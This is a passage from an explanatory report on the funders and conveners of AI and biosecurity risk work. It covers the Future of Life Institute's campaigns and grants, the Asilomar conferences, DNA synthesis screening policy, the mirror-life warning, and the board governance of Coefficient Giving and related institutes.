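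The pause letter, published in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, and called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused in response, but the letter got newspapers and politicians to discuss whether AI development was moving too fast, which FLI's closed meetings could not have done.

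The 2025 statement goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 106,000 people have signed it. The requirement for public support gives FLI a reason to campaign, because the public could keep the ban in place even if scientists were satisfied.

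### Where the money goes now

FLI's list of eight institutional grants for 2025, worth about $7.1 million, is very different from the list of 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes their purposes:

| Recipient or project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Unmasking AI" | Examining threats from AI and the links between large technology companies and governments |
| CARMA | Research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and promoting that research |
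| "Organized Intelligence" | Discussion of AI's ethical and spiritual side, informed by faith and based in Utah |
| Foresight Institute | Expanding its existential hope programme |
| HITRECORD | Film, television and online content about AI risks |
| "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" | Guiding AI development to protect families |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | General support |
| Talos Fellowship | Starting careers in European AI policy |

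Half of these grants mainly fund outreach to the public or particular communities. Only CARMA's clearly pays for research on the risks of advanced AI. The list covers just over a quarter of the money FLI gave to charities that year, and FLI made many of its other grants through separate calls for proposals. One earlier call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, offered up to $5 million for projects to involve the public and affected groups in decisions about AI.

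FLI has also expanded its own activities. It once relied on volunteers and a few well-chosen guests, but now has the budget of a sizeable campaign group. Its spending on everything except grants to other organisations rose from about $9 million in 2024 to more than $19 million in 2025, though some of this pays for ordinary staff and offices. In 2024 it spent about 11% of its $17 million budget on media and outreach, and 5% on events and travel, according to the unaudited figures on its website.

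### Can a campaigner still convene?

The 2015 conference worked because people who disagreed trusted FLI to host them. FLI would find it much harder to hold the same meeting today. The founders of DeepMind helped to organise the first one, but FLI now wants governments to ban what companies like theirs are trying to build. A company that sent its scientists might be named in FLI's next campaign, and its lawyers would probably object to their going. A sceptical academic might also worry that attending would look like support for a ban.

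The institute's campaigning can also affect its grants, because an applicant who opposes a ban may expect reviewers to judge the proposal more harshly for that, even if they would not. Buterin, whose gift paid for most of this work, has complained about the institute's turn to politics.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can take a public position and still attract people to its meetings. It published its letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and leaders of the AI industry came to its Asilomar conference 18 months later. Most of them were not making weapons, and campaigning seems to drive away mainly the people whose work it attacks. Since 2023, those people have included the developers of the most advanced AI systems, whom FLI most needs to persuade if it wants voluntary restraint.

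FLI has stopped relying on voluntary restraint. Tegmark argued in February 2026 that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy, and that lawmakers should write limits into law (Future of Life Institute). In its call for public engagement, FLI argued that the people AI will affect have had too little say in decisions about it. The guests in San Juan were mostly academics, technology companies and people already worried about AI, which supports that complaint. FLI also refuses donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, so it can criticise them without losing income.

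Whether FLI was right to turn to campaigning depends mostly on whether companies would have slowed down if someone they trusted had asked them privately. The Asilomar principles give little reason to think they would have. But campaigning makes sense only if it leads to laws, and if it fails, FLI may have neither laws nor a seat at the companies' meetings.

### Other conferences

Other organisations have taken over much of the work of bringing experts together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit there. The association has members and regular conferences, which makes it closer to an ordinary academic society than FLI's early meetings were, so young researchers can take part without knowing the organisers. FLI helps fund the association, which lets FLI support a broad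 meeting without hosting it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to the Puerto Rico model. Since October 2023 they have privately brought together small groups of senior scientists, many of them from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That red line is more specific than most of the Asilomar principles, and an engineer could at least try to test whether a system had crossed it. Like FLI's guests, the scientists cannot force companies to comply, though some of them advise governments that can.

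FLI still organises meetings, but it now seeks participants who can make binding commitments. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York on autonomous weapons with six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others. Ministers and United Nations officials at the forum called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty in November. FLI first asked for a ban on such weapons in 2015, when it had only a list of signatures to present to governments.

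## Biotechnology: grants, exercises and restricted meetings

Asilomar was already famous among biologists when the Future of Life Institute drafted its AI principles there. Molecular biologists had met there in February 1975 to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. Organisers of meetings on dangerous technologies have imitated that conference ever since. Meetings on biosecurity, the effort to prevent and withstand dangerous outbreaks, cannot fully follow the model because some of what the experts know could help an attacker.

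### Asilomar in 1975

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Everyone observed the pause, the first of its kind in science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 people came to the meeting at Asilomar, most of them researchers, with a few lawyers and journalists. The US government paid for it through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation.

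The participants agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described two kinds of precaution. Physical containment meant careful technique, protective cabinets and, for the riskiest permitted work, isolated laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do little harm. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time. The NIH issued similar guidelines in 1976.

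The scientists acted partly to protect themselves. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, who attended, remembers the lawyers warning that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead. The historian Matthew Cobb agrees in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that fear of harsher federal rules persuaded most of the scientists.

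Cobb notes that nobody came from China or the global South, few women attended and virtually all the participants were white. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda because they expected the subject to cause alarm, and justified this by pointing to the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons (South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025)). The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and some of its delegates at Asilomar were involved in it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting also excluded the ethics of altering human genes.

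A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a central technique. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public by then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

Later conveners copy Asilomar because it seemed to work. A small group met for four days and produced specific rules, and the research went ahead without a disaster. In Cernea Clark (2025), *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice University historian Luis Campos describes three competing memories of the meeting. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless interruption of good science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape outside control. In an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Benjamin Hurlbut argues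 that the meeting's legacy is the habit of scientific self-regulation, more than any particular rule.

Meetings modelled on Paul Berg's 1975 Asilomar conference usually lack two advantages that it had. Only a handful of laboratories could do recombinant DNA research at the time, and most of them depended on one government funder, the National Institutes of Health, which could enforce the rules. Without such a funder, the conference would have produced only voluntary principles, as the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference on AI did.

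### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Campos, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy and the Science History Institute in Philadelphia brought about 300 people from six continents to Asilomar in February 2025. They tried to correct the omissions of the 1975 meeting. The guests included social scientists, activists, artists, members of Indigenous communities and 60 younger researchers. Biological weapons were on the agenda this time, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public control of biotechnology.

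The meeting had five themes instead of one, so it could not end in a single vote. Participants drafted "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 30 people, about 10% of those present, agreed to sign. This threshold was far below the 90% that the Future of Life Institute had required for its AI principles. A low threshold lets a minority publish something specific, but a government cannot tell whether the participants who did not sign an entreaty agreed with it, objected to it or never read it.

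The guest list was wider, but Cobb reports that hardly anyone debated experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though the organisers had explicitly proposed the subject. Nor did people discuss gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, or changes to human embryos. One of the younger participants complained in an account on GMWatch that most attendees effectively worked in biotechnology.

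### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom analysed information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The mousepox study that worried him in 2002 is a standard example.

If several scientists make the same dangerous discovery, one scientist's caution is not enough to keep it unpublished. Suppose ten laboratories have a result that nobody should publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Researchers therefore have good reason to consult each other before they publish, and to give weight to a colleague who objects.

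Reviewers often disagree about what is dangerous. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of two bird flu studies. The scientists paused their research in the meantime. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted to support publishing both in full, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

Because of these concerns, private funders and conveners invite people they already know or can vet, and may divide a meeting so that only a few attendees see the technical material. They ask colleagues to review papers before publication, sometimes before a full draft exists. They may also describe a grant vaguely, or leave it off a public list, if its purpose would point to an unfixed weakness.

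Outsiders then have trouble checking the work. A sceptic who asks for evidence of a danger may be told that the evidence is too dangerous to share. Most of those who can see it are people the funders trust, and many depend on the same few grants. If they share a mistaken assumption about how easily someone could make a weapon, outside critics can't see the evidence they would need to correct it.

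Defenders of secrecy reply that a secret can be published later, while a published method cannot be withdrawn, and that one successful attacker could do more harm than many honest readers could prevent. This argument is persuasive for laboratory details but much less so for the size of a grant, the names on a committee or the policy a grantee is lobbying for, none of which would help anyone make a pathogen. Outsiders often lack even this information. In GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups describe their own work, Coefficient Giving and the pandemic fund Sentinel Bio both list recent grants without amounts. A newsletter is not a set of accounts, but an outsider who wants to know how much of a think tank's budget comes from one donor has to look elsewhere and may not find out.

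A third party can sometimes hold the sensitive material. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had found a gap in the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. The team warned suppliers before publication so that they could improve their software, and it left the most sensitive data out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a small organisation in Geneva, keeps the data and vets researchers who ask to see them. Sceptics can therefore check the claim without making the data public, but only if IBBIS approves them.

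### The main grants

Open Philanthropy gave its early biosecurity grants mainly to established American institutions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) received about $6 million for its biosecurity work in the same period. Multi-year grants of this size let a centre hire permanent staff, who can advise ministers in the first week of an outbreak. They also make the centre dependent on the donor, because few other foundations fund work on extreme biological risks on this scale.

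Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has given hundreds of millions of dollars and expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026). If that money comes from the $1 billion set aside for catastrophic risks this year, biosecurity will get about a tenth of the total. In a message in *Open Thread 428* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the team said it wanted to expand its grantmaking "quickly and significantly" because there may be little time to reduce the danger.

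Applicants had until 11 May to send at most 500 words. The team aimed to answer by the end of June and then expected to spend one or two months investigating the best ideas. It named four priorities:

- slowing transmission, with stockpiles of masks, air filters and disinfectant vapours
- technical safeguards, such as checks on DNA orders and tests of what AI systems can help people do
- policy and advocacy
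- field-building, through fellowships, events and journalism

Coefficient Giving was much less likely to fund diagnostics, vaccines and drugs, or sequencing to detect unknown pathogens early, though it did not rule them out. It has also funded Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on masks and clean air, to make its own grants. Blueprint's first request for proposals is about detection, so Coefficient may indirectly fund work that its own team considers a low priority.

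Newer funding has different goals. Intercept, a $500 million fund that was hiring its first senior staff in July 2026, aims to end all respiratory infections, including ordinary ones. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation now has a head of "bio-resilience", Dan Wattendorf.

### Event 201 and the Munich exercise

A tabletop exercise is a discussion of an imaginary crisis. Players act as ministers, executives or advisers, and organisers give them news reports and casualty figures that get steadily worse. The players must make decisions with incomplete information, and the organisers then write a report with recommendations. Open Philanthropy helped fund two of the best-known exercises.

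| | Event 201 | Munich exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2019, New York | March 2021 |
| Organisers | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation | NTI with the Munich Security Conference |
| Players | 15 | 19 |
| Imaginary outbreak | A new coronavirus that spreads naturally from animals | An engineered strain of monkeypox virus that terrorists release |
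| Imaginary deaths after about 18 months | 65 million | About 270 million |

Event 201's organisers asked governments and companies to plan together before a pandemic. Their seven recommendations included larger international stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines quickly, continued travel and trade, and better ways to counter false information. NTI's report on the Munich exercise recommended a clearer system of international alerts, national plans that start automatically at an agreed level of danger, and a fund to help poorer countries prepare. It also proposed a UN mechanism to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin and a new body to reduce the risks of biological research.

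An exercise is poor evidence that its scenario is likely or that its recommendations would work, because the organisers choose both. It is better at exposing confusion that officials can resolve soon afterwards, as when a health minister discovers that she and the transport minister each expected the other to decide whether to close an airport.

Within three months of Event 201, a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan. Many people online claimed that the organisers, and Bill Gates in particular, had planned the pandemic or known it was coming. On 24 January 2020, the Johns Hopkins centre said that the exercise was not a prediction and that the centre did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. The World Health Organization later estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a quarter of the scenario's toll.

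NTI's fictional attack also happened to coincide with a real outbreak. It was set in May 2022, the month monkeypox, now called mpox, began to spread widely outside Africa. The accusations persisted even though the scenario's virus was engineered and caused a global catastrophe, while the real outbreak was natural and led to about 140 reported deaths in its first year.

The coincidences are less surprising than they look, because organisers choose plausible threats and real outbreaks will sometimes match them. Two other coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and scientists had watched monkeypox for decades, so both were obvious choices for a realistic scenario. Event 201's organisers streamed it live, which gave conspiracy theorists hours of footage of officials discussing a coronavirus. A closed meeting would have given them less material to edit, but outsiders would have had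 to rely on the organisers' account of what the players said.

### From NTI's meetings to IBBIS

IBBIS, the new body that NTI proposed after Munich, grew out of NTI's work on synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world, and a supplier that checks its orders can catch some dangerous material before shipping it. NTI and the World Economic Forum brought together suppliers, scientists and policy experts, whose January 2020 report called for a common way of checking orders. NTI then brought in technical experts to build free software that small suppliers could use. In February 2024 it launched IBBIS as an independent organisation in Geneva, with the software as its first big project.

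To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Most orders are harmless, so the checks must be quick and cheap. They also have to be nearly universal, because a customer refused by suppliers that screen can still go to one that doesn't. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so American rules alone would leave a large gap. This was a good reason to base the new organisation in Geneva, since a Chinese company may be more willing to adopt a standard from there than one from a security group in Washington.

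Screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for years, though many large suppliers did it. On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued a stricter policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with approved software. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must also block any job that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full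 effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had the same gap, because they too depended on federal grants. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every supplier that sells in the United States. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, helped to organise the letter, and senior staff of Sentinel Bio also signed it. Sentinel has paid IBBIS and another group to write a standard for checking customers.

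Some large suppliers want a law because careful firms now compete with firms that save money by not checking. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. For instance, large suppliers could support paperwork that small competitors cannot afford.

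Private donors paid for much of the software, draft standards and years of discussion that officials could draw on when they wanted a rule. But neither donors nor IBBIS can stop a supplier from selling to an unknown customer, so enforcement depends on the government.

### The mirror life warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things almost exclusively use right-handed DNA and left-handed building blocks for proteins. "Mirror life" would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

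In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might not recognise a mirror bacterium until it had caused a fatal infection. Natural predators might not be able to eat it either. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists thought that a sufficiently robust one might still find enough to spread, and supported this with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms, and changed their minds after studying the evidence (The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

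The researchers who warned about mirror life chose publicity over secrecy, although a warning this detailed could interest someone who wanted a weapon. The choice was reasonable because nobody can build mirror life yet, and the people who might do so by accident are ordinary scientists who need persuading. The European Union, the United States and China had also funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. A private warning to a few security officials would not have reached most of the laboratories involved.

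The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has organised or paid for much of the discussion since. Coefficient supports it, and the Sloan Foundation made a grant in 2024 for a series of "scientist-led dialogues" (*Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*). The fund coordinated conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people that two American universities hosted with support from the fund and an NIH grant.

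The fund has also worked through better-known institutions. It requested and sponsored a US National Academies workshop on mirror biology, and it provides the secretariat for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. The group's co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. People of this standing are unlikely to endorse a statement just because a funder wants them to, and the National Academies have their own procedures. But the fund helped to bring about the National Academies workshop, the Carnegie group and three university conferences, which matters to anyone counting them as five separate expressions of concern.

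The warning about mirror life has spread quickly, although mirror life does not exist yet. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have concluded that it could be catastrophic for humanity. In 2026 NTI and a Chinese arms control association said jointly that nobody should ever create it, and the British government promised to work on the risk. None of these statements is binding on laboratories, and the Carnegie group is still preparing its recommendations on where to set limits.

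It is difficult to decide which mirror-biology research to restrict. Mirror molecules already exist and could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Banning all of them would give up those benefits for little safety, but a ban that covered only the finished organism might come too late. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research with other aims could also bring mirror life closer, which makes the decision harder.

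The research organisation RAND argues for acting early to prevent the creation of mirror life, since it sees few reliable warning signs and thinks the first successful experiment might already be too late to contain. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's strategy. Open Philanthropy concluded the opposite about molecular manufacturing in 2015, when it thought waiting was safe because observers would see the technology coming. RAND also rejects secrecy as unworkable and destabilising, since the materials and skills are available worldwide, and it wants the United States to start with China.

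### Extreme scenarios and ordinary outbreaks

Critics worry that donors concerned with extinction have pulled biosecurity towards its most extreme cases. The Johns Hopkins centre provides some evidence for this. In 2017, the year of its first large grant from Open Philanthropy, its staff published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", meaning sudden disasters that governments and companies could not control. The phrase now names a field with fellowships, job boards and a newsletter. These opportunities may lead young researchers to study engineered pandemics instead of cholera.

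Some specialists also doubt that the extreme cases are as likely as donors think. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) shows that even the Soviet programme, with thousands of staff, struggled because laboratory skill is hard to write down and pass on. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar in London, argued in 2017 that governments with weapons programmes deserved more attention than terrorists. Neither was writing about Open Philanthropy's grants. AI could weaken the argument about skill if it can coach people through work that once needed years of practice, and Coefficient wants to fund tests of whether it can.

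The usual reply, that the same measures help against ordinary outbreaks, is truer of some measures than others. Cleaner indoor air would reduce influenza every winter, even if no one ever releases an engineered virus. A stockpile of masks meant for essential workers in a catastrophe may go unused during a bad flu season. Screening DNA orders and banning mirror life do nothing against a virus that jumps from a bat to a farmer.

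Coefficient's priorities weaken the reply further. Diagnostics, vaccines and drugs are among the best tools against ordinary outbreaks, but its 2026 call placed even the versions designed for unknown pathogens outside its main interests. Coefficient can argue that these areas are not neglected, because governments and companies already spend heavily on them. But then the case for the programme is that it pays for what others leave out, and the benefit to ordinary patients is a bonus from some of its grants.

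It is harder to say how much ordinary work the donors have displaced. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, about fifty times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026, so private money can hardly have redirected the whole field. Donors have much more influence over the few think tanks and university centres that advise governments on pandemics. In June 2026, delegates from 88 countries met in Kuala Lumpur for a health security conference whose programme included mirror biology. At the time, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a natural relative of Ebola, was growing, and money for pandemic preparedness was short.

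## Who controls the institutes

The board of directors controls a US nonprofit. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and usually elects its own new members. A state attorney general can sue directors for misusing charitable money, but not for making poor choices with it. Donors can stop giving. Staff have influence because they decide which proposals reach the people who approve them. At a university centre, the university employs the staff and can overrule the director and the donors.

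In this field, one person often holds several roles. Jaan Tallinn is a founder, director and donor of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Cari Tuna chairs the organisation that advises her on her giving.

### The boards in 2026

Coefficient Giving is a group of legal entities. According to its *Our Structure*, its grants come from the Good Ventures foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and an advocacy arm, but most of its staff work for two other entities that make no grants. Coefficient Giving Research studies causes and evaluates results, and Coefficient Giving LLC investigates and recommends grants.

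Four people govern the LLC: Tuna, her husband Dustin Moskovitz, the chief executive Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell. The research body has the same board, with Rakesh Mehta in place of Hassenfeld. Tuna and Moskovitz, the donors, therefore have half the votes on each board. They hardly need a majority, since they could give their money elsewhere. In 2025 they paid the operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. But Good Ventures had no employees, so the couple relied heavily on Berger's staff. According to Forbes India, Tuna does not usually talk to grantees, but she and Berger take a weekly walk to discuss strategy and the pace of giving.

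All four of the LLC's managers have ties to Coefficient. Two fund it, one runs it, and Hassenfeld runs GiveWell, a charity it supports. Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board. GiveWell caps contributions from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its running costs, which limits its dependence on them for those costs. The cap does not apply to the much larger sums that Coefficient gives to the charities GiveWell recommends.

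The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has five directors, who set its policy positions together with its staff. Tallinn has been a director since the beginning, and FLI says he is the only donor who influences those positions. In the early 2020s the other four directors were also founders: Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Victoria Krakovna. Krakovna was a researcher at Google DeepMind at the time, although FLI refuses donations from large technology companies.

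Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, is its interim president forty years after it opened. Allison Duettmann led the institute before Peterson's return. Foresight Institute's *About* lists four directors, a treasurer and a secretary. James Bennett is another founder, and Sonia Arrison's investment firm backs Foresight's AI hubs. Dean Tribble runs Agoric, a blockchain software company, so he has a professional interest in the decentralised technology that Foresight promotes.

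| | Coefficient Giving LLC | Future of Life Institute | Foresight Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Four managers | Five directors | Four directors |
| Donors on the board | Tuna, Moskovitz | Tallinn | Arrison, through her firm |
| Conflict of interest policy | Public summary | Policy linked from its website | Form 990 must state whether one exists |

The three institutes are connected more by money than by shared directors. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI, totaling $1,912,000. Its 2020 grant of $176,000 made up about a third of the contributions FLI received that year, and Vitalik Buterin's gift ended that dependence in 2021. Tallinn helps govern FLI, which gives grants to Foresight, and he also funds Foresight himself through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Manifund, the company that administers that fund has two board members, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad.

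### What the institutes publish

The governance section of Form 990 requires a charity to state how many of its voting directors are independent, whether any have family or business ties with each other, and whether it has a written conflict of interest policy. The charity must also name US organisations to which it granted more than $5,000, but it can report grants to individuals as a total, so the form need not identify the individual researchers Foresight supports. Foresight puts its latest return and audit on its website. The body that recommends Coefficient's grants is an LLC that is not itself a charity and files no Form 990, so outsiders learn about it mostly from what Coefficient chooses to publish.

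Coefficient's searchable grants database is incomplete. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. According to Manifund, the database shows $324.3 million for Coefficient's entire main AI fund that year, so at least about $27 million is missing.

Open Philanthropy's explanations have also become shorter. It inherited GiveWell's habit of publishing its reasoning at length, but in a 2016 essay on openness, Holden Karnofsky said it would do less of this because writing for the public took a lot of staff time and few readers used the detail. Outsiders can still learn from a short entry who received the money, but not what doubts the staff had.

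None of the three institutes publishes a list of the applications it refuses. This is reasonable because a public rejection could hurt an applicant's chances with other funders, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a funder's critics do worse than other applicants. A funder could publish total refusals by subject and type of applicant without naming anyone.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is the most detailed public account of how any of the three handles personal ties. Staff who investigate grants must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict, such as by telling the other people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or requiring the investigator to withdraw. Staff must disclose any gift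 worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse.

The policy accepts that many staff have close ties to the organisations they fund, and that these ties give them useful information. It covers "team members", but the public summary has no rules for donors. It requires disclosure to colleagues, not to the public. Open Philanthropy had gone further in 2017, when it publicly disclosed such ties for its most controversial grant.

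### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote on its page about the grant that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the extra money for research.

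The page also disclosed several personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, where Open Philanthropy was paying for a seat that Karnofsky would take. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Disclosing these ties was unusually candid and gave critics most of the facts they needed, but it did not make the judgement independent. Under Coefficient's current policy, ties this close would at least have raised the question of whether to use an outside reviewer. Finding one would have been difficult, because few people understood both AI and its risks in 2017 and many of them knew each other. But a reviewer without AI expertise could still have asked how a single director would change the company's course.

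The seat gave Karnofsky information and a vote. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually collected only about $130 million in donations, nearly a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year gave it much less influence after that.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei and others from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. She and other directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not sustain the decision against opposition from employees and investors.

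A director also has a legal duty to the organisation they serve, so Karnofsky could not simply act for Open Philanthropy and had to keep OpenAI's secrets. Coefficient now discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards for this reason. It suggests they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead. This avoids the conflict but gives up the vote that Open Philanthropy wanted in 2017.

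### The Nya Dagbladet affair

In 2022 FLI sent a letter of intent for a $100,000 grant to the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish online newspaper. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo*, which investigates the far right, made the letter public. *Expo* described Nya Dagbladet as right-wing extremist, and the American outlet *Vice* called it pro-Nazi. The press also reported that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet.

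FLI said it rejected the application after further checks showed what kind of publication was involved, and that it had paid nothing and never would. It condemned Nazi ideology and denied that the proposal was a favour to a relative, arguing that Shapiro would not have gained from it.

Nobody has produced evidence that money changed hands, so the accusation that FLI funded the newspaper is false. FLI's explanation is less reassuring about how it made grants. Tegmark is Swedish, and anyone who reads Swedish could have learned of the newspaper's reputation in an afternoon, but FLI discovered the problem only after sending a letter of intent. Such a letter is not a payment, but an applicant may hire people or turn down other offers because of it.

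FLI had also grown very quickly after Buterin's gift, but its board still consisted of five founders. If Tegmark and his wife had both recused themselves because of his brother's connection, three directors would have been left to decide. A board of nine with several outsiders could more easily have decided without two members, and one of the outsiders might have asked who had checked the applicant.

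FLI's directors have adopted an internal conflict of interest policy. Under pressure from journalists, FLI also wrote a statement on Nya Dagbladet, which is one of the few detailed public explanations any funder in this field has given for a refusal.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so it had no board that could prevent its closure. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for the institute over three years, much of which was conditional on successful hiring. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

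The freeze made this kind of grant nearly useless, because a donor who pays a university centre to grow depends on the university to create the posts. Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, called its end "death by bureaucracy". Oxford gave little explanation. It said it regularly considered how best to organise its research, and acknowledged the institute's contribution.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute for most of its life, put some of the blame on the institute in its final report (2024). He wrote that it wanted to hire quickly and work across disciplines inside a faculty with slow procedures and its own idea of philosophy. It also put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university, and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. Only the faculty could explain why the disagreement lasted more than three years.

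Some people blame the closure on Bostrom's reputation. In January 2023 he published an apology for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and Oxford investigated. The freeze came more than two years before the apology, so the controversy over the email cannot have started the conflict. It may have made the faculty less willing to keep the institute, but there is no public evidence either way.

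The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the institute and left Oxford in 2021 to become a nonprofit, which let it hire and raise money independently but made it rely more on donors. In its conflict of interest policy, GovAI reported that most of its funding had so far come from Open Philanthropy. The policy required staff with a moderate conflict to withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict to avoid discussing it as well. Such rules cannot shield an institute from the influence of its main donor's opinions, because staff already know them when they choose their next project.

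### Shares in AI companies

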